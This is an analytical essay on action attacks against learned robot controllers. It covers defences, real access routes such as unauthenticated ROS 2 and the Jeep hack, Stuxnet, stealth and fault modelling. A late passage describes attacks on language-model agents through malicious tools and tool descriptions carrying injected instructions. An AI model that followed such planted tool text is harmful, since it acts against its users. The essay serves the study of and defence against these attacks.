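A system that detects an attack must also respond to it. A car may be able to brake, but a drone can't simply switch off its motors. Tan and colleagues describe control systems that estimate the disturbance and compensate for it, including one for groups of agents that estimates how each agent would have behaved without the attack. They doubt that similar recovery is practical for deep reinforcement learning, because trained policies tend to go further off course once they are on an unfamiliar path. Training on disturbed episodes should reduce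 this problem, so robust training and detection may work better together than alone.

### Limits on actuators

A designer can also limit how far or how fast the actuator moves. The limit has to act after the point where the attacker interferes, or it restricts only the policy. It can't stop a small, steady push. The attacker may also be able to change a limit set in software, though a mechanical stop is harder to tamper with.

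The right limit on commands depends on whether the defender expects an attacker who can only add to them or one who can replace them. The model car leaves its lane under a push of +3 because it can steer by at most 2 units. If the wheels and the policy could both use up to 4, the policy could cancel the push and hold the car 0.6 metres off centre. But an attacker who can replace commands could use the wider range to drive the car out of the lane in two steps instead of three.

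### Can anyone defend against an attack that bypasses the policy?

A 2020 survey by Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports the view that action attacks can't be defended against because they bypass the policy. They do bypass it within a single step, since they change the action after the policy has chosen it.

A policy can be trained to withstand action attacks because it chooses again at the next step. It can then correct the error, and training can teach it to avoid places where one wrong movement is fatal. Tan and colleagues' landers and Nie and colleagues' Hopper agents all did much better under attack after such training. McMahan and colleagues' proofs also support this, showing that the best defence is easier to compute against action attacks than against observation attacks.

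The defence can also be outside the policy. Authentication works on the command channel, where the attacker interferes, and a monitor can detect the effect of this interference without information about how the policy chose the command.

Training cannot protect a policy acting alone from a strong enough attacker. It cannot keep the model car in its lane under a push of +3, or help a robot whose attacker replaces every command. The defender has to keep such an attacker out of the command channel, or detect the attack early enough for a separate system, such as an independent brake, to take over.

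## Whether action attacks matter outside simulation

The landers and walking robots of earlier sections exist only in simulators, where a researcher can change any command by editing a number. A sceptic could accept all of those results and still argue that action attacks matter only in theory:

1. The attacker must be able to write to the command channel, and outsiders rarely can.
2. Anyone who can write to it can do harm directly, without computing small, well-chosen changes.
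3. The weakness lies in the system around the agent. A conventional controller, which engineers design from equations instead of training, would suffer too.
4. There is no known case of anyone attacking a learned controller this way.

Jiang and colleagues object that existing attacks on observations and actions assume free access to the agent's interfaces, an assumption that "rarely applies" in practice. They give commercial game platforms and self-driving cars as examples of systems that keep attackers out.

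The other objections are implicit. In some demonstrations the attacker takes over the machine, which suggests that an intruder has no need for subtle changes. Lee and colleagues come close to making the point about conventional controllers when they credit control engineers with studying actuator attacks first. The lack of real cases shows in researchers' choice of tests. Wu and colleagues list only simulated tasks for the two attacks they describe on a single agent's actions.

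Even if all four premises are true, the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow. If an intruder can do harm without computing anything, research on optimal attacks is less useful, but the intruder is just as dangerous. An attack that would also harm a conventional controller is still a problem, though one for security engineers as much as for AI researchers. Only the premise about access bears directly on whether an attack can happen.

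### Getting access to the commands

Many robots run on ROS 2, software that passes messages between a robot's programs, including commands to its motors. ROS 2 can authenticate and encrypt these messages, but the operator has to turn this protection on. *RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on robots controlled by a language model, assumes that the protection is off, which "remains the common configuration in practice". When it is off, a compromised program on the robot, or an attacker on its network, can send messages that the other programs will accept.

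Some commercial robots have had the same weakness. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites a vulnerability disclosure showing that robots made by Ghost Robotics used a control protocol that didn't authenticate commands, so an attacker could take control without breaking any encryption.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of security in humanoid robots, lists a flaw in the encryption protocol that let attackers resend old messages even with security enabled.

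An attacker may also get in through software that the operator installs. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, used this method to take over a physical robot arm while the operator's display showed it doing its normal task. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials with ROS 2's security features on and in all 100 with them off. The features didn't help because they protect messages only after they are sent, and the attacker changed the messages before that.

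To see how exposed operators are, Shen and colleagues counted 4,429 ready-made software packages for ROS. The main verified publishers accounted for almost 90 per cent of the 74.7 million downloads, and about 4,400 packages from other publishers accounted for the remaining 7.6 million. Nothing suggests that these packages are malicious, but each runs with the kind of access that Jiang and colleagues consider rare.

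Some attacks don't require the ability to write commands. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), researchers flooded a mobile robot's network with traffic. The flood changed no commands and packet loss stayed below half a per cent, but commands arrived late. The robot therefore didn't do what its controller had told it to do at that moment, and it often stopped mid-route. This attacker can make the robot stop but can't choose where it goes, and so has much less control than one who can write to the channel.

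These studies show that outsiders can get access to some robots, but they don't measure how common this is. A robot in a well-run factory with an isolated network may be much harder to access than a research robot with default settings.

### Stuxnet, a Jeep and Ukraine's power grid

Outsiders have also reached the actuators of conventional systems. None of the following cases involved a reinforcement-learning agent.

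Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached the industrial controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), the worm changed the speed of motors for short periods over several months. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes an earlier version that raised the pressure inside the centrifuges while the operators saw recorded readings from normal operation. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

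In the version of Stuxnet that Langner describes, the plant's own control program kept running intact, but the worm stopped its commands from reaching the machinery. This resembles an action attack, though not a pure one, because the worm ran inside the controllers and also falsified readings.

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) describes how two security researchers, Miller and Valasek, took control of parts of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile phone connection. They reached the internal network that carries messages to the engine, brakes and steering. In a 2015 demonstration for the magazine *Wired*, the Jeep lost power on a motorway and kept slowing down even when the journalist driving it pressed the accelerator. The researchers could also disable the brakes at low speed. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

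In December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's team for industrial security. A year later, a second attack cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. Cherepanov (2017), in *WIN32/Industroyer*, analysed malware that the attackers very probably used. The malware could automatically send commands to switches and breakers in the grid's own communication protocols.

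Remote access to a command channel is therefore a real threat, and Stuxnet and the Ukrainian attacks used it to do physical or economic damage. Both probably took skilled teams and long preparation, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do. The Jeep hack is better evidence because only two people carried it out, although they were experts and spent a long time on it.

### Observation attacks need access too

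Many observation attacks face the same objection. Gleave (2020) pointed out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that most earlier work let the attacker edit the victim's observations directly, which is "rarely possible". Other drivers can influence what a self-driving car's camera records, but they can't add noise to pixels of their choice or make a building disappear.

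On a robot that runs ROS 2, sensor readings and motor commands may pass through the same message system, so an intruder who can alter one can often alter the other. *BadWAM* (2026) reports an attack on the camera data of a world-action model, a robot controller that also predicts what it will see next. Small changes to the images, chosen to alter the robot's movements as much as possible, reduced the success rate from 96.5 to 43.1 per cent. Anyone who dismisses action attacks because intruders lack access should dismiss this observation attack for the same reason.

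However, an attacker can also change what the victim sees by changing the world in front of it. Gleave and colleagues did this with a rival agent in simulated games between two humanoid robots, such as a penalty shoot-out and a race past a blocker. They trained the rival against a fixed victim for less than 3 per cent of the victim's own training time. In those two games, the rival reliably beat most victims by lying on the ground in positions that made them act badly. It never stood up or touched them.

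Gleave describes a test to check that the rival won through what the victim saw. The victim always received the same false position for its opponent, which made it worse against normal opponents but much more robust against the trained rival. Training the victim further against the rival also helped, but repeating the attack produced a new rival that beat the retrained victim, this time by tripping it up.

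A printed pattern can serve the same purpose. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), the attacker may place one patch where the robot's camera will see it, but can't command the robot or alter its controller. The attacker needs no access to the robot's software during the attack, but must query the victim model and use information from inside it to design the patch.

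Action attacks have no comparable route, because changing the executed action requires electronic or physical access to the command channel or the actuator. Pushing the robot or blocking its path isn't an action attack, since the robot's commands still take effect.

The objection about access therefore applies to action attacks as a group and to observation attacks that edit the data, but not to observation attacks that work through the camera. Breaking into the command channel is harder than attacking through the camera, but an intruder who succeeds may need to know very little about the policy.

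### When a small change is worth the effort

Most of the recorded attackers did not compute subtle changes. In Ukraine they opened breakers, causing an obvious power outage. Shen and colleagues' attacker watched the robot arm through its camera and steered it from a keyboard.

They write that producing different commands was relatively simple, but hiding the attack with realistic false sensor reports took considerable work. They tested the false reports in 100 attacks against each of four detection methods, and between 87 and 100 attacks escaped each one. This supports the sceptic's view that an intruder with full control doesn't need an optimal change of action.

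Whether action attacks matter outside simulation remains an open question when an intruder has only partial control. In 2015, Miller and Valasek could turn a Jeep's steering wheel remotely, but only when the car was in reverse at low speed. Another attacker may control only one motor out of eight, have control for only two seconds, or be limited by a mechanical stop that software can't override.

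For an attacker who can only slightly alter motor commands, choosing the right change can decide whether the attack works. In simulated tests by Nie and colleagues, the worst small changes could do far more harm than random ones of the same size. An attacker who can replace every command has little need to search for the worst change.

A small change may also stay hidden for longer. In the windy version of the model car, with the same limit on false alarms as before, Russo and Proutiere's formula gives the number of steps that the best detector needs to notice a steady push of u units:

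ln(10,000) / 0.5u² ≈ 18 / u²

A push of 1 unit goes undetected for about 18 steps, a push of 0.5 for about 74, and a push of 0.1 for about 1,800. Smaller pushes give the attacker more time but do no damage, because the policy corrects for them. The push of 0.5 leaves the car only 0.1 metres off centre, and the push of 0.1 leaves it 2 centimetres off.

Subtle changes therefore suit targets where small errors add up or where even one does damage. A factory robot that drills every hole half a millimetre out of place can ruin a month's production. Stuxnet is the clearest recorded case. Langner concluded that its makers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out slowly so that the operators would blame poor equipment.

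Machine-learning papers seldom measure whether anyone would notice an attack. Wu and colleagues write that action attacks are markedly stealthy in tasks such as robot manipulation, because small deviations can build up unseen, but they give no detection rate. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* gives a rate for a detector that looks for a pattern in the timing of messages between controller and robot. An intruder who intercepts the messages disturbs that pattern. The size of the change to the robot's speed, whether 1 per cent or 100, makes no difference to a detector that checks only timing.

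In tests, the detector caught all 20 attacks that altered velocity commands and raised one false alarm in 20 tests without an attack. With so few trials, the true rate of missed attacks could be above 10 per cent. The detector also works over a five-second window, during which a robot moving at 1 metre per second could travel 5 metres. In Shen and colleagues' attack, by contrast, the robot did something completely different while the operator's display looked normal. How hard an attack is to detect depends at least as much on what the defender monitors as on the size of the change.

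### What learning adds

Controllers that aren't learned largely share this vulnerability to action attacks. If an attacker weakens a motor or changes a steering command from 0 to +2, the machine moves in the same way whether or not a learned controller gave the original command. Lee and colleagues trace work on detecting and recovering from attacks on control systems back to 1989.

Subtle attacks aren't new either. The survey of four-legged robots cites a 2020 study by Dong and colleagues in which carefully designed false signals destabilise the control of a robot's joints. It also cites work on remote-controlled robots in which an attacker alters the robot's motion while the operator sees normal behaviour. Some of these attacks work even on encrypted commands, because certain kinds of encryption let attackers change a message they can't read.

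Learning does change what a defender can calculate in advance. The model car has a simple rule for steering, so we can work out by hand how strong a push it can withstand. Lee and colleagues note that engineers turn to reinforcement learning for systems too complex to model accurately. Nobody can do this calculation for such systems, so the defender has to find the limits by testing. The results on random changes suggest that ordinary tests will miss the worst cases.

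A learned policy may also respond badly to situations that were rare in its training. Guo and colleagues found signs of this on a real robot arm, which they trained on recorded demonstrations of a task with a bowl and a plate. The π₀ model succeeded every time in normal conditions, whether trained on 25, 50 or 100 demonstrations. Under disturbances, its success rate was 37.5 per cent with 25 demonstrations, 60 per cent with 50 and 65 per cent with 100. These figures combine disturbances to the robot's actions, camera images, surroundings and instructions, so they don't isolate the effect of altered actions. They do suggest that a learned controller's success in normal conditions is a poor guide to how well it handles disturbances.

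An attack can be easier to prepare when the controller is learned. Attacking a conventional plant usually requires understanding its equations, but an attacker with a working copy of a learned controller and its simulator can train an attacking policy by trial and error, as Lee and colleagues did in 2020. If a manufacturer installs the same policy in thousands of robots, an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. This is also true of conventional controllers with identical software, but attackers can find a neural network's weak points automatically.

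If a controller keeps learning while in use, an attacker can cause it to learn bad behavior that persists after the attack. A conventional controller with fixed settings does not have this weakness. But learning also helps defenders, because they can retrain a policy on disturbed actions without first working out the equations that describe the machine.

Researchers could test how much learning adds to the vulnerability by running a conventional and a learned controller on the same machine and attacking both with the same attack budget. If both lose the same amount of performance, learning is not the source of the weakness on that machine. If the learned controller loses much more, part of the weakness is in its policy.

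### Learned controllers on real machines

Learned policies already command physical actuators, though neither system described here was under attack. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici, Buchli and colleagues, 2022), a policy controlled the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld, Loquercio and colleagues, 2023), a policy flew a drone and beat human champions.

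There seems to be no public record of a hostile action attack on a learned controller. This is weak evidence of safety, because such controllers have only been in use for a short time, and in few places where an attacker would have much to gain. An operator might also mistake an attack for a worn motor and never report it.

Experiments on hardware have begun to provide evidence. Guo and colleagues disturbed the calibration of their robot arm's motors and interfered with the serial link that carries data to the arm. Under these disturbances, models without special training often failed to grasp the bowl and sometimes knocked it over. The disturbances weren't attacks, because they weren't chosen to do the most harm, but they affected the same channel an attacker would use.

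Shen and colleagues, by contrast, attacked a real robot arm, but they don't say whether the program that commands it, which they call a policy model, was learned. Besides altering the policy's actions, the attack sent it false sensor reports, so the policy kept planning for a simulated arm that was doing the task correctly. It couldn't correct the real arm because it never saw where the arm was. This is more dangerous than an action attack alone, but it doesn't show how well a learned policy resists one.

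Language-model agents are a looser comparison. They act by calling tools, which are programs that search files, send messages or run code. The tool call corresponds to the commanded action, and what the tool does corresponds to the executed action. If the agent makes a sensible call but the tool does something harmful, the result is much like an action attack.

*MalTool* (2026) studies tools with harmful behaviour hidden in their code. For the attack to succeed, a user has to install the tool, the agent has to choose it for a task, and the code has to do the harm. The attacker may write a misleading name or description to get the agent to choose the tool. This step is closer to an observation attack because it works through what the agent reads. The action attack begins after the agent has chosen the tool. If the tool then reports that it did what the agent asked, the agent, like Shen and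 colleagues' policy, has no error to correct.

Success rates for attacks on tool use can be misleading as evidence about action attacks. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tested 405 modified tools on language-model agents. The attacks succeeded 42 per cent of the time on average, with rates for individual tools between 2 and 88 per cent. Many of these tools have altered names, descriptions or inputs. One, for example, includes an instruction to use another tool instead. The agent then makes the bad call itself, and the tool may carry it out exactly. The 42 per cent therefore mainly measures how easily the agents are misled, not what happens when someone changes a call an agent has already made.

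### Wear, load and delay

Altered actions matter even if no attacker ever reaches the command channel, because machines don't always move as commanded. *Keep on Going* lists slow actuators and mechanical wear among the causes of movement errors in humanoid robots. A heavy load can have a similar effect, since a motor that lifts an empty gripper as commanded may not lift it as far when it holds a full bucket.

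Researchers often model such faults as a fixed percentage error in each motor. If the policy commands aᵢ for motor i, the executed action is

ãᵢ = (1 + δᵢ) · aᵢ

where δᵢ = −0.1 means that the motor delivers 10 per cent less than it should. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) compares two ways of choosing these errors. One draws them at random within a limit. The other searches for the worst combination with differential evolution, a method that starts with many candidates, tests each over several episodes, and combines and alters them to find ones that lower the robot's reward further. The search doesn't need the policy's weights, so a manufacturer can use it to test a controller from another company.

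This model covers only some faults. As *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) acknowledges, a fixed percentage can represent a worn motor but not a delayed command or a motor that has reached its limit. In Chen and colleagues' simulated tests, delay reduced the success rate of each of the seven robot models to between 42 and 59 per cent of its normal level.

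Ordinary faults differ from attacks mainly because nothing steers them towards the worst case. But a fault can push steadily in one direction, and this alone makes it more harmful than random noise. The table shows four kinds of action error from Guo and colleagues' simulated tests, with the physical causes they suggest. Sizes are percentages of each command's full range. The last column gives the same model's results after training that included worst-case action errors and disturbed inputs.

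| Error in the action | Possible cause | π₀'s success rate | After robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Random, up to 2% | Noise in motors and sensors | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| Constant, 1.5% | Wear or poor calibration | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| 5% chance of an extreme value | Corrupted message | 52.7% | 58.7% |
| 5% chance of a sudden jump | Electrical surge or mechanical shock | 51.7% | 59.7% |

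The constant error was smaller than the largest random error, yet it left π₀ with about a third of the success rate. Random errors partly cancel out from one step to the next, as they do for the model car, while a constant error keeps pushing the robot the same way. Robust training helped most against the constant error, but the robot still failed more than half the time. A badly calibrated motor can therefore make a robot fail much more often even without an attacker, at least if the robot's policy learned from recordings.

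Manufacturers have reason to look for the worst combination of faults even if nobody ever attacks, because a combination that is rare in any one robot can still occur by chance in a large fleet. Suppose a robot has eight motors, each either sound or worn, and falls over only when one particular set of them is worn. An attacker who knew which motors to weaken could make the robot fall every time. If all 256 combinations are equally likely, a single robot has a 0.4 per cent chance of having the bad one, and a manufacturer with 10,000 such robots should expect about 39 of them to have it.
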